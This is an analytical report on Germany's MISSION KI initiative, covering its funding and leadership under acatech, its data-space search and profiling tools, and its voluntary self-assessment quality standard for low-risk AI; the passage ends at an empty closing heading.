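# MISSION KI: Germany's national initiative for AI and the data economy, led by acatech

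## How MISSION KI was founded, funded and led

MISSION KI was a German federal project that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 with about €32 million of public money. KI is the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence, and the project's full name was the National Initiative for Artificial Intelligence and Data Economy. Its three tasks were to make data easier for AI developers to find and use, to write a voluntary quality standard for AI systems, and to help AI research reach the market. The project was housed inside an academy and had no legal power over companies. It was neither a research institute nor a grant fund, although one of its start-up programmes included some funding.

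MISSION KI was led by acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which has its head office in Munich and other offices in Berlin and Brussels. The federal and state governments have mandated it to advise politicians and the public, and it describes its advice as independent and science-based. Its members are scientists and engineers, and it also has a Senate of leading figures from technology companies, industry associations and the large research organisations. Up to twelve members of the governing board come from the general assembly and up to six from the Senate, according to acatech's *Executive Board*, so business can hold a third of the elected seats.

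acatech uses the term "data space" for a decentralised arrangement in which companies and public bodies exchange data under common rules and standards. Each participant decides who may use its data, for how long and for what purpose.

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. MISSION KI wrote its quality standard for systems below the high-risk threshold, which it called low-risk AI.

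### From NITD to MISSION KI

Volker Wissing, then federal minister for digital and transport, launched the project in Berlin on 15 May 2023. It was originally called the National Initiative for AI-based Transformation to the Data Economy (NITD). The announcement, acatech's *Wissing launches initiative for AI innovations "Made in Germany"* (2023), already specified €32 million in funding, a deadline at the end of 2025 and the choice of acatech to build the initiative.

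In the German version of that announcement, *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*, the NITD is a *Hebelprojekt*, a "lever project" meant to create conditions that other digital projects need. The English version has "flagship project" instead, a phrase the project's deputy lead was still using in 2025. But the government kept a separate list of flagship projects, and MISSION KI was not on it. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2025), the government's written answer to a question from the opposition, has an annex with a column for flagship status, where the entry for MISSION KI is "no".

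The initiative took its new name, MISSION KI, in Mainz on 24 November 2023. According to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), it announced a consortium to develop AI testing standards the same day and chose Berlin and Kaiserslautern as sites for two AI centres. acatech now described the initiative as a joint project with Wissing's ministry, the BMDV.

After the early election of 2025, a new government moved digital policy from that ministry to a new Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). acatech's later project page, *MISSION KI*, lists the BMDS as funder but still quotes Wissing as minister.

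### The money

Most sources put the federal funding at €32 million, but the later project page lists €32.5 million without explaining the difference. Rounding or a small increase could account for it.

In the annex to its January 2025 answer, the government reported that the project had a budget of €1.95 million in 2023 and spent all of it. In 2024 it spent €11.41 million of a €15.36 million budget, or about three quarters. The annex is dated 20 December 2024, so the 2024 spending figure may leave out some late payments.

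These sums add up to €13.4 million, about 42 percent of the total, after about 60 percent of the project's running time. To use the full sum, acatech would have had to spend about €19 million in 2025, more than it had spent until then. A slow start is normal for a project that has to hire staff and find partners first. But acatech's later page does not include spending for the final year, so the €32 million is best read as the sum the government made available. The government expected MISSION KI to reach its goal by the end of 2025, though it warned that the missing 2025 federal budget put several other projects in the same table in doubt.

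It is much harder to establish where the money went, because the annex's columns for outside contractors and their payments are empty for MISSION KI. Yet in October 2025 Fraunhofer ISST, a software research institute, reported that MISSION KI had commissioned three companies, ida, Think-it and Nexyo, to adapt data-space technology for the media industry. Most likely, the ministry gave acatech a grant and acatech hired the contractors. The family ministry gives that reason for leaving the contractor column blank in some of its own rows. By contrast, the economics ministry's row for a different data programme lists acatech itself as a contractor, at about €10.6 million for 2022 to 2024, for work that included running the German hub of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure initiative.

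Neither the annex nor acatech's pages on MISSION KI include the grant notice, a breakdown of the funding among the three aims, or the value of any subcontract. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much the quality standard or the centre in Kaiserslautern cost, or compare either cost with its results.

### Who ran it

Peyman Khodabakhsh led the project from the launch, and acatech's later page still lists him as project lead. Simon Boffen was his deputy by March 2025, when eco, the German internet industry association, interviewed him about the project in *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025). Manfred Rauhmeier, acatech's managing director and a member of its board, ranked above them. A July organisation chart from acatech (2024) shows him in charge of an internal unit for "transfer", acatech's word for projects that put research into practical use.

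The Senate was also supposed to take part in the work. The German launch release promised the "operational involvement" of its more than 100 members, while the English version said only that they would be involved in putting the initiative into practice. Neither explained what senators would do. acatech's 2024 annual report praises the Senate's activity in topic networks and working groups but does not connect it with MISSION KI. Senators may have helped informally, through contacts and introductions, but acatech's reports offer no evidence of this.

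Running such a project was unusual for an advisory academy. In the foreword to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the board wrote that its transfer projects went beyond science-based advice, because acatech was building networks of companies, institutions and researchers who would develop solutions together. acatech advises the government on digital policy and also spends government money to carry out that policy, and these two roles can conflict.

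Under a change acatech made in October 2024, practical transfer projects would start inside the academy and then move to the acatech Stiftung, a legally separate foundation. acatech said this would separate independent advice from work on applications, and gave the growing importance of the projects as its reason.

MISSION KI itself most probably stayed at the academy until it ended, although acatech no longer wanted to keep such projects there. acatech's 2024 report discusses it among the transfer projects but does not say that it changed hands. Boffen told eco in March 2025 that acatech was implementing the project, and in October Fraunhofer ISST directed interested parties to a project team "at acatech". The later project page gives Khodabakhsh's address at the academy and does not mention the foundation. A transfer would also have meant moving the grant, the staff and the contracts with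 little more than a year left to run.

### Three aims, twice reworded

The three aims kept their outline from start to finish, but acatech changed what it promised under each of them.

| Aim | Launch, May 2023 | Renaming, November 2023 | Later project page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Link data spaces from different sectors in a prototype; encourage common standards | Link data spaces across sectors and countries, to widen the data available for AI | Develop open-source tools for finding, using and sharing data across data spaces |
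| Quality | Develop and try out testing methods, leading to uniform standards; plan one centre | Create testing standards and, based on them, a voluntary quality label; set up centres, the first two in Berlin and Kaiserslautern | Develop a voluntary quality standard; advise companies through the centres |
| Growth | Improve conditions for new AI companies; design tailored funding | Bring investors together with start-ups; offer non-financial help to researchers who found companies | Run a fellowship for founders; match start-ups with small and medium-sized companies |

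Some of these changes only make the plan more specific as work gets under way, but two are more substantial. The voluntary label of November 2023, which an earlier version of acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*, called a "seal of quality", has become a standard on the later page. A standard sets out how to check a product, rather than showing buyers that it has passed. Small and medium-sized companies looking for AI suppliers have also replaced the investors who were prominent in the third aim at the end of 2023.

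### The case for the project

At the launch, acatech argued for MISSION KI by saying that Germany was a leader in basic AI research but that most successful AI products came from large American companies. It gave no figures for either statement. The federal government evidently still saw a commercial gap three years later. The research ministry's AI roadmap of May 2026, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, sets a target of 4,000 German AI start-ups by 2030, four times the number in 2025.

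The explanations for why good research earned so little centred on data and standards. Wissing thought AI developers needed easy access to data, clarity about future standards, and funding programmes that suited them. Boffen attributed the data problem to isolated silos, regulatory requirements and a weak "data culture". According to acatech's 2024 report, even departments of the same company cannot use each other's data because the formats differ or the interfaces are missing. On standards, acatech argued in November 2023 that many people see AI as a black box, and that a quality label would give private and industrial users something to rely on, making German products easier to sell.

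This diagnosis is the least supported part of the case. Missing data and standards could explain why a country strong in research sells few AI products, but so could a shortage of capital, computing power or skilled staff. Neither Wissing nor acatech tried to show which of these mattered most. The 2026 roadmap calls for far more computing capacity, new ways of financing start-ups, more AI specialists and lighter regulation. It also describes data as a current bottleneck for AI, which supports the first of MISSION KI's aims. In 2023, the idea that a voluntary label would increase sales was a hypothesis that could have been tested only by putting a label into use.

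acatech concluded from this diagnosis that a "neutral actor" should step in. The launch documents leave most of the reasoning unstated, but it probably starts from the fact that competing companies will not readily let a rival write the rules for sharing data or testing products. A small firm also has little reason to build common infrastructure at its own expense. acatech had a precedent in the Mobility Data Space, a marketplace for traffic and vehicle data that it had prepared and that later became an independent organisation. Rauhmeier called that experience a blueprint for further data spaces.

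The project's neutrality is open to question. acatech had no AI product of its own to sell, but the launch release that described the project as neutral also said that a Senate drawn largely from technology companies and their associations would be involved in its operations. This does not make the project partisan, but its neutrality depended on how acatech handled those interests, and the launch documents give no detail on that.

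Criticism in parliament was aimed at the government's digital strategy as a whole, of which MISSION KI was one small part. In late 2023 the CDU/CSU, then the main opposition group, complained that the government had scattered digital policy across many ministries and had never created the dedicated digital budget it had promised. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzungs- und Finanzierungsstand der Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2023), the government replied that each ministry funded its projects from its own budget. About a year later the group, with future chancellor Friedrich Merz among the signatories, complained that the public could not follow the strategy's progress. The government pointed to its progress reports and to an advisory board that had published an assessment of every flagship project.

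The assessments the government cited in that second reply did not cover MISSION KI, which was a lever project and so fell outside the flagship list. The strategy's progress database did not fill this gap, because it measured projects against milestones that the responsible ministries had set for themselves.

### After December 2025

MISSION KI's partners, including the German electrical engineering association VDE, presented the finished quality standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025, according to VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025). acatech's project page gives December 2025 as the end of the project.

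The OECD's catalogue of AI tools gives December 2025 as the project's end date. *MISSION KI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's separate database of national AI policies, still listed the project as "active" after an update on 25 December 2025. The two are compatible, because the project had a few days left when the analyst updated the entry. The entry was also not updated carefully, since it still names the BMDV as the responsible ministry, months after the BMDS had taken over.

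Neither acatech's page nor the federal roadmap of May 2026 names a successor to MISSION KI. The roadmap does not mention the initiative, although it covers many of the same areas. It calls for test centres by 2028 and lists, among existing ones, the AI Quality & Testing Hub in Hesse, a former member of MISSION KI's consortium. For founders, it includes AI NATION, a programme with hubs in Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt that offers money and mentoring over six months. It also calls for wider data ecosystems by 2030. On this evidence, MISSION KI closed on schedule, and the government now pursues the initiative's aims through other programmes, several of them under other ministries. The roadmap does not assign any of these programmes to maintain MISSION KI's standard or its data tools.

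## Data spaces and the search for usable data

MISSION KI's work on data grew out of the Mobility Data Space, acatech's earlier marketplace for transport data. The marketplace dates back to 2019, and acatech later handed it to a non-profit operating company, DRM Datenraum Mobilität GmbH. Representatives of the federal states and several public and private companies joined as partners in October 2021, according to acatech's *Mobility Data Space*.

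### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a start-up is building a parking app and needs to know which spaces in a city are free. A car park operator has that information. The operator publishes a description of its data (metadata) on the Mobility Data Space portal, while the data stays on its own computers. The start-up searches the portal and learns from the description who holds the data. The two companies then sign a contract on terms that the operator sets, and the operator's system sends the data directly to the start-up's system, typically through software called a connector. According to acatech, since 2024 a provider can also publish the description alone and decide about access when somebody asks.

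An open-data portal involves no such bargaining. One example is the Mobilithek, which Földi (2025) describes as Germany's national platform for open mobility data. Transport companies and infrastructure operators supply much of its data because EU and German rules oblige them to. On a central commercial platform, the operator stores everyone's data in one place and makes the rules. This makes searching convenient, but customers can find it hard to leave. In its 2024 report, acatech warns of the technical barriers and costs that companies face when they try to switch away from the large American cloud providers.

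A data space avoids that dependence but has drawbacks. Nobody holds all the data, so nobody has a complete view of it, and each owner may describe its data differently. Owners also have less control than acatech's frequent use of the word "sovereignty" suggests. Once the start-up has a copy of the parking data, the operator relies mostly on the contract to prevent misuse.

This leaves AI developers with three practical problems: finding a dataset, judging its quality, and using it with data from another data space. MISSION KI commissioned software to address all three.

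### Daseen and its data profiles

MISSION KI presented a dataset search engine, Daseen, at a digital ministry data conference in December 2024. acatech developed it with partners including the firms beebucket and deltaDAO. Daseen searches several data spaces and data portals at once, and its public test version was free and required no registration.

A search engine of this kind depends on good descriptions of the data, but many datasets have poor descriptions or none. The partners therefore built a second program, the Extended Dataset Profile Service (EDPS), which writes descriptions automatically. In the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, acatech explains that the data provider runs the EDPS at its own site, through a connector. The program reads the dataset and produces a "data profile", which the provider can publish without moving the data. Users then search the profiles, by hand or automatically,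 and Daseen displays the quality information next to each result.

For a table of hourly traffic counts, a profile could show the number of rows, the period covered and how many values are missing. A developer could then rule out a useless dataset in seconds, without first negotiating a contract. But the profile cannot show whether a roadside sensor counted correctly, or whether traffic in one city is a fair sample for a model meant for the whole country. The developer also has to trust that the provider ran the profiling program on the data it is offering.

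MISSION KI tested its data tools in the Mobility Data Space and in Pontus-X, according to Boffen's interview with eco. Pontus-X is a decentralised network for sharing and selling data, on which deltaDAO has built its own commercial platform. EuroStack's supplier listing *deltaDAO AG* says Pontus-X controls access without an intermediary. Testing there was practical, but a partner's own technical environment is an easy place to test. Boffen gave no results from either test.

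There is just as little evidence that people use Daseen. The section for user-submitted use cases in its OECD entry is empty, so the entry offers no example of a developer who found data through Daseen and built something with it. This proves little by itself, because few people who try a piece of software report it to an OECD catalogue.

### FAIR Digital Objects

Two good datasets may still be incompatible. They may come in different file formats, but software can usually convert those. A harder problem is that both may have a column called "speed" that lists the speed of each passing car in one dataset and an hourly average in the other. Merging these columns as if they held the same measurement would produce meaningless results.

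MISSION KI's solution was the FAIR Digital Object (FDO), where FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An FDO combines a detailed description of the data, a reference to its location and a persistent identifier in a form that software can read. The identifier works like a book's ISBN and stays the same if the file moves. GWDG (2025), a scientific data-processing company in Göttingen, presents the concept as a way for repositories and analysis tools from different fields to interpret one another's data.

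In January 2024 MISSION KI commissioned five institutes to build an infrastructure for FDOs, and they showed a demonstrator at a conference in Berlin on 20 and 21 March, according to GWDG's *MISSION KI funding project on data exchange standards presented* (2024). The partners included two Fraunhofer institutes, RWTH Aachen University and DIN, the German standards body. They planned adapters so that existing data spaces would not have to start again. These small programs translate between FDOs and technology already in use, such as the Eclipse connector software and the Asset Administration Shell, a standard digital description of industrial equipment.

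acatech wrote in its 2024 report that the prototype provided, for the first time, a standardised framework for the secure, widespread use of data in research and industry. That is a large claim for a demonstrator finished two months after the contract. Fraunhofer FIT's *FDO One* is more careful. It describes FDOs as a "potential standard" whose integration with existing technologies still needs rigorous testing, above all where security matters. Fraunhofer FIT was one of the institutes doing the work, so its caution deserves more weight than the annual report.

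A larger second phase began in April 2025, with GWDG leading a consortium of 18 partners. GWDG's *FAIR Data Publisher* describes plans for modular services for publishing and linking FDOs, trials in several specialist fields, an evaluation under business conditions, and the release of all results and software as open source. One partner, the software company IndiScale, worked on a tool that turns unstructured files into FDOs, as its *FDO Connect* describes. This may matter more to a small company than the architecture, because its data is likely to sit in folders of documents and spreadsheets that nobody has time to label. GWDG scheduled the work to end on 30 September, which left under six months to complete it. The consortium presented initial results at a meeting on 1 and 2 October 2025.

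### The Media Data Space

In 2025 MISSION KI's three contractors adapted the design of the Mobility Data Space for the media industry. The broadcasters ARD, ZDF, RTL Deutschland and ProSiebenSat.1 joined the German Press Agency (dpa) to test a shared data infrastructure, as reported in TVBEurope's *German broadcasters partner to test decentralised, AI-integrated data ecosystem* (2025). Fraunhofer ISST lists the use cases: checking whether news reports are authentic, detecting deepfakes with shared AI models, making audience data comparable, personalising content, and jointly fine-tuning language models. MISSION KI hoped to derive a general standard for new data spaces from these tests.

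The Media Data Space relied on "compute to data", which means that the AI model moves to the data, whereas in the parking example the data moves to the company that wants to analyse it. The EDPS already worked this way on a small scale, since its profiling program runs at the provider's site.

Deepfake detection shows why broadcasters might prefer compute to data. Suppose ZDF and dpa want to train a common detector, and each has an archive of genuine footage and fakes its staff have caught. To pool the clips on one server, both would have to hand over unpublished material, including pictures of people they have promised to protect. Under compute to data, a copy of the detector is sent to each organisation and trained there on its own clips. Training changes the numbers inside each copy, and only those numbers leave the two organisations. An operator combines them into one improved detector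 that both receive. The clips and the notes on which ones are fake stay where they are. If the detector needs no further training, a newsroom can run it on a suspicious video and share only the result, or nothing.

The protection is limited because a trained model can retain traces of its examples, which a determined attacker can sometimes recover. The numbers that leave ZDF can therefore still reveal some of its data. Each organisation also has to let outside software run on its archive and needs the computers to run it. Large broadcasters can manage that, but acatech notes that smaller editorial offices often lack the resources for digitalisation.

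acatech was meanwhile helping to run a European project on similar ground. The Trusted European Media Data Space, a consortium of 40 organisations, started in October 2023 and also covers fact-checking and personalisation, with acatech leading the work on governance. A national pilot could feed into a European system or compete with it for the same participants. Neither Fraunhofer ISST nor TVBEurope explains which of these the German partners intended.

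The partners were due to evaluate the tests in Munich on 16 October 2025 and then decide whether to set up a permanent Media Data Space from 2026. They do not appear to have published the result. acatech's project page, still online in 2026, lists the Mobility Data Space and the Culture Data Space as acatech's pilots, but no media data space. A permanent space backed by Germany's biggest broadcasters would probably have attracted some publicity, so the lack of it is weak evidence that the space was not set up. It does not show how well the deepfake detection or the other use cases worked.

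### Do owners want to share?

acatech's case for these tools was that a wealth of data lies almost unused in silos, and that better descriptions would allow developers to find and evaluate it. This is convincing where owners would share but nobody knows what they have. In Flanders, one of nine test sites for a European mobility data space that acatech coordinates, more than 500 entities hold counts of passing cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and use them only locally. They probably have little commercial reason to keep such figures secret, so a common catalogue could make a real difference.

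Other owners have good reasons to withhold their data. Fraunhofer IVI's *Mobility Data Space*, a white paper on the technology, distinguishes between data that owners release slowly because formats, interfaces or a common access point are missing, and sensitive data such as passenger flows. Transport companies and mobile networks collect this sensitive data, but data protection and trade secrets largely prevent its use across companies. A search engine doesn't remove those obstacles. Compute to data is the more promising of MISSION KI's ideas for sensitive data because it at least reduces what an owner has to give away.

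Payment could persuade some owners to share their data, and the Mobility Data Space allows them to charge. But the examples acatech chose for its 2024 report do not show a company releasing data to AI developers that it would otherwise have kept. The software company Solita helps towns display parking and traffic information, using data that was already public on MobiData BW, the state of Baden-Württemberg's open-data platform. The tyre manufacturer Bridgestone uses vehicle data to find potholes and reports road conditions to municipalities.

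The most direct criticism comes from Bitkom, an association of more than 2,200 digital companies. *Daten, die bewegen*, its 2025 paper for the new parliamentary term, says the Mobility Data Space has met the original expectations of a central data hub only to a limited extent. Bitkom thinks the marketplace took on too many jobs, from technical infrastructure to networking and running events, and overlaps with the Mobilithek. It recommends that the government concentrate federal money on a single platform, the Mobilithek, and that the Mobility Data Space fund itself in competition with others.

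Bitkom represents companies that would have to comply with any new duty to share data, and it opposes such duties unless somebody first identifies a concrete use and weighs the costs. Its complaint about the marketplace does not depend on its members' interest in avoiding these duties. Bitkom also supports part of acatech's diagnosis, writing that potential data providers and users are often unaware of each other and that many do not know that data spaces exist or what they are useful for. It proposes an AI-based search for the Mobilithek in which users could describe their problem instead of naming a dataset, an idea similar to Daseen's.

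MISSION KI offered reluctant data owners mostly technical assurances. They keep their data, set the terms and, with compute to data, need not send it anywhere. Boffen acknowledged in the eco interview that the project had to protect business interests. To address the overlap between Mobilithek and the Mobility Data Space, the operators have made some Mobilithek data available through the latter since the end of 2024. Bitkom knew of this link but still asked for a clearer division of work.

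Usage figures would settle much of the argument. acatech's 2024 report gives the attendance at a community event (115) but not the number of datasets on offer, contracts signed or transfers completed. Bitkom welcomes a federal evaluation of the Mobilithek and the Mobility Data Space but does not report its findings. A better test began in 2025, when the marketplace introduced a membership fee that rises with a company's turnover. Its backers had earlier advertised the absence of significant third-party charges. If most companies stay and pay, they presumably get something from it. Showing that it helps AI developers would also require figures on how many of those companies train AI with the data.

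### What still runs in 2026

The Mobility Data Space has the clearest future, and it had its own operator before MISSION KI began. Its paid memberships have evidently not yet replaced public funding. IAV, an engineering company, has announced a partnership with it to help companies and public bodies develop and test data-based transport services, with funding from the Federal Ministry of Transport.

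In July 2026 acatech's foundation, the acatech Stiftung, agreed to cooperate with Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association. According to Gaia-X's *Bringing data spaces into practice* (2026), the aim is to move data spaces from development into broad use. Manfred Rauhmeier, speaking for the foundation, said that "the phase of concepts is behind us". The association has spent about ten years on the technical foundations, and the agreement suggests that data spaces are still not widely used. The partners mainly plan joint initiatives, events and publicity. The announcement mentions the Mobility Data Space but none of the tools that MISSION KI commissioned.

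Those tools have a less certain future. GWDG led the development of the FDO software and would be the natural choice to maintain it, but its project page does not commit to doing so after September 2025. The partners put the code for Daseen and the EDPS on the public code-sharing site GitHub, where other developers can reuse it. acatech's catalogue entry does not name anyone who will fix faults in that code or pay to keep the search site online.

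## The voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI

MISSION KI's second aim was to give people reason to trust AI products that the law barely regulates. The label it promised in 2023 became a procedure for companies to assess their own systems and write a report on the result.

### Label, standard, certificate or self-assessment

In a self-assessment, a company checks its own product, often against a standard. MISSION KI's standard is not a formal standard, because a small group of organisations wrote it for a single project. Bodies such as DIN and ISO issue formal standards after a long procedure in which interested parties comment on drafts and seek consensus.

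An independent body issues a certificate to confirm that it has examined a product and found that it meets certain requirements. A quality label, or seal, is a mark that buyers can see. Somebody has to own the mark, decide who may use it and withdraw it from companies that no longer deserve it.

Independence matters most to buyers who cannot judge a product themselves. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (2023), a paper on what AI certificates offer consumers, gives baby food and lifts as examples. Hardly any customers can test whether these are safe, and a complex AI system is no easier to test.

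### How the label became a report

Six organisations set out to develop the label in November 2023: VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, the testing firm CertifAI, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany, and TÜV AI.Lab, which works for Germany's TÜV inspection companies. According to VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), the label would also set minimum requirements for the market.

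MISSION KI presented a first version of the standard in October 2024. In his eco interview in March 2025, Boffen still spoke of "an efficient quality certification". The final standard and its testing portal followed on 26 November 2025. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes the company's proof of quality as a test report and does not mention a label.

MISSION KI almost certainly never issued a label. Neither acatech nor VDE describes a finished label, a body that awards it or a product that carries it, and neither explains the change. One likely reason is that a label needs a permanent organisation to support it, and MISSION KI had about five weeks left when it presented the standard. Independent testing would also have made the procedure more expensive for the small companies it was meant to help.

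CertifAI is missing from VDE's 2025 list of partners, which otherwise matches the 2023 list. It may have left the consortium, or VDE may have omitted it. The remaining partners knew the subject well, but several also sell testing or advice, so they had a commercial interest in a standard that companies would need help to apply.

### What the law requires of low-risk AI

Below the high-risk threshold, the AI Act requires some openness about the use of AI but sets no general requirements for accuracy, fairness or security. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this level as a residual category for systems that do not belong in any other. Other laws, such as those on data protection and product liability, still apply.

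The transparency duties cover only some of these systems. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so software can recognise it as artificial, and organisations that publish deepfakes must generally disclose them. These marks concern the origin of content, not its quality. In *Neue KI-Kennzeichnungen* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, warned that they do not even guarantee that content is genuine.

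The EU has meanwhile reopened the Act. In its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), the European Commission proposed giving existing generative systems more time to add the machine-readable marks. It also proposed dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and having governments encourage such training instead. Parliament and the member states then negotiated a compromise (Council of the EU, 2026) that determines what is left of the training duty and when older systems must carry the marks. But the Commission had not proposed any quality requirements for low-risk AI, so the gap MISSION KI wanted to fill most probably remains.

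A company also has to establish that its system is below the high-risk threshold. The exceptions are narrow under draft guidelines summarised by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. A system in one of the Act's listed high-risk fields is exempt from the strict rules only if it does not significantly influence the outcome of a decision and does not profile people. A good MISSION KI report would not protect a company that had misclassified its system.

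### Six dimensions of quality

The standard has six quality dimensions, which acatech divides into criteria in its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The questions in the last column below are examples, several based on explanations in VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026).

| Dimension | Criteria | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Does the system stop safely when it receives faulty data? |
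| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks aimed at AI | Could somebody manipulate the training data? |
| Data quality, protection and management | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access | Did several people label the same examples, to catch mistakes? |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation | Does the system put any group at a disadvantage, even indirectly? |
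| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability; external communication | Can somebody find out why the system made a recommendation? |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision | Can an operator intervene in time? |

The dimensions are based on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission convened. The guidelines also influenced the AI Act, which should make it easier for a company to move from the voluntary standard to the legal requirements if its product later becomes high-risk. But two of the guidelines' seven requirements, accountability and social and environmental well-being, have no dimension of their own in MISSION KI's standard. None of its criteria covers electricity use, for example. The testing company TÜV SÜD does consider energy efficiency for its own test mark, which it offers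 for low-risk products such as factory robots.

For the detailed checks, the consortium drew mainly on three existing documents. VDE SPEC 90012 is VDE's specification for describing how trustworthy an AI system is. AIC4 is a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The third, Fraunhofer IAIS's testing catalogue, has six dimensions and more than 200 criteria, according to *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026). A start-up would struggle to work through all of that, so MISSION KI's procedure begins by narrowing down what matters.

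### An assessment, step by step

acatech gives AI for power distribution as an example. Suppose a start-up sells a system that recommends how a town's utility should spread electricity across the local grid. The start-up first describes the use case: the system's purpose, its main components, its connections to other systems and the conditions in which it runs. In this case, engineers approve every recommendation and separate equipment prevents dangerous overloads. The second detail matters legally, because the AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity.

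The start-up then carries out a protection needs analysis. It considers what harm could follow if the system did not work as intended, and rates the need for each requirement as high, moderate or low. It must always assess reliability, but can exclude other dimensions, wholly or in part, under conditions the standard defines. acatech expects transparency to matter most here, since operators and regulators must be able to check why electricity went where it did. It gives non-discrimination a minor role because the decisions depend on technical parameters. That is reasonable for routine balancing, but less so if the system also recommends which districts lose power in a shortage.

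The start-up then turns to the test catalogue, which uses the VCIO method to break each value down into criteria, indicators and observables. For transparency, one branch could look like this:

- **Value:** transparency
- **Criterion:** explainability
- **Indicator:** engineers can understand why the system made a recommendation
- **Observable:** the screen shows which measurements influenced the recommendation most

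Each observable receives a grade from A, the strongest, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades correspond to concrete expectations, such as an analysis the company has carried out, a measure it has put in place or, where relevant, a risk it has explicitly accepted. The company is supposed to support its grades with documents and technical tests. The open-source testing portal guides the company through these steps, stores the documents and gives access to testing tools.

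Finally, the company combines the grades for each criterion and compares the result with the minimum required for the protection need. A high need requires an A. acatech's catalogue entry does not give the minimums for moderate and low needs, so the B and C in the third column are assumptions. The protection needs and the grades reached are also invented.

| Criterion | Protection need | Minimum grade | Grade reached | Result |
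|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and robustness | High | A | A | Met |
| Traceability and documentation | High | A | A | Met |
| Explainability | High | A | B | Not met |
| Human supervision | Moderate | B (assumed) | B | Met |
| Avoidance of unjustified bias | Low | C (assumed) | C | Met |

The start-up fails because of one B. It could improve its explanations and assess them again, but the same system would have passed if the start-up had rated the need for explainability as moderate. The protection needs analysis therefore affects the outcome as much as the grading does.

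The result also depends on the rule for combining grades, which acatech's entry does not include. Suppose the start-up has an A for showing the influential measurements, an A for explanations that engineers understood in a trial, and a B because it has hardly tested the explanations during power cuts. If the lowest grade counts, explainability gets a B and the system fails, but if the most frequent grade counts, it gets an A and the system passes.

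The entry also contains two accounts of what a company needs to pass. One requires every criterion to reach its minimum. The other, which probably describes an earlier version, requires a sufficient overall result for each of the six values. Under that version, excellent documentation might make up for poor explanations, since both fall under transparency.

A company can ask an outside body to validate its assessment, but it does not have to. Either way, the procedure ends with a report that applies only to the version of the system assessed. The result becomes invalid if the company changes the system's purpose or modifies it significantly, or if outside conditions change materially. For the power system, a large number of new electric cars could invalidate the result, because the model was trained on data from a time when people used electricity differently. A start-up that updates its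 software every week will have to decide each time whether the change is significant.

### Would a good report help a company sell?

Boffen argued that companies using the standard would stand out through comparable quality criteria and could therefore become more competitive. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Buyers find it hard to tell good low-risk AI from bad.
2. A common standard gives them information they can compare across products.
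3. They believe the result, even when the seller produced it.
4. They then prefer assessed products, or pay more for them.
5. The additional sales are worth more than the assessment costs.

Some evidence suggests that buyers are uncertain. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* reported that only 53 percent of people who use AI trust its answers to be correct. The TÜV companies sell testing, so they benefit from such findings, but the general point is plausible. Business customers can at least try a system before they buy it, though a short trial will not show how it handles rare events.

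Results are less comparable than Boffen suggested. Two companies can both pass after setting different protection needs for similar products, and a buyer would have to read both reports in full to see the difference. VDE expects the standard to give public buyers uniform criteria for comparing products, but these are of little use if each bidder chooses how strictly to apply them. Public authorities could avoid this problem by setting the protection needs themselves in a tender and asking every bidder to meet them.

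The biggest problem for the argument is that the company that wants to sell the product decides how much protection it needs, collects the evidence and awards the grades. A careless company can produce a report that looks much like a careful one's. In *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, the journalist René Hesse (2026) reported on a representative survey of 1,009 people by the pollster forsa for TÜV-Verband. Only 6 percent trusted manufacturers most with safety checks, while 55 percent chose independent testing organisations. The survey covered the general public, and a utility's technical staff may be more willing to judge a supplier's evidence for themselves.

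acatech's answer is that the procedure requires evidence and not just opinions. Documents and technical tests allow others to verify the grades, and a company whose customers want more assurance can pay for external validation. This is a good answer if buyers actually get to see the evidence. A start-up may not want to show a customer its training data or a list of its system's weaknesses, and then the customer is left with the grades.

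acatech describes the test as a plausibility check, so even an honest pass shows only that the documented measures appear appropriate for the needs the company identified. The standard does not quantify residual risk, the risk that remains once those measures are in place. A utility could not learn from a pass whether the system gives a harmful recommendation once a year or once a century. In the same entry, acatech also writes that a successful test confirms that the application fulfils the necessary quality standards, which a buyer could easily mistake for a guarantee.

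The consortium sensibly did not require a probability of failure. Start-ups rarely have enough operating data to estimate how likely a rare failure is, and a made-up figure would be worse than none. But without a figure, buyers cannot tell from the report which of two passing products is safer.

VDE also presents the report as a basis for discussions with investors, customers and regulators, and as a way for companies to find weaknesses in their own systems. These benefits are more modest than the competitive advantage, but they are a stronger argument for the standard because they do not require a label or buyers' trust in a self-awarded grade. If the start-up discovers that nobody has tested its explanations during power cuts, it has learned something useful even if no customer reads the report.

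### Use since the launch

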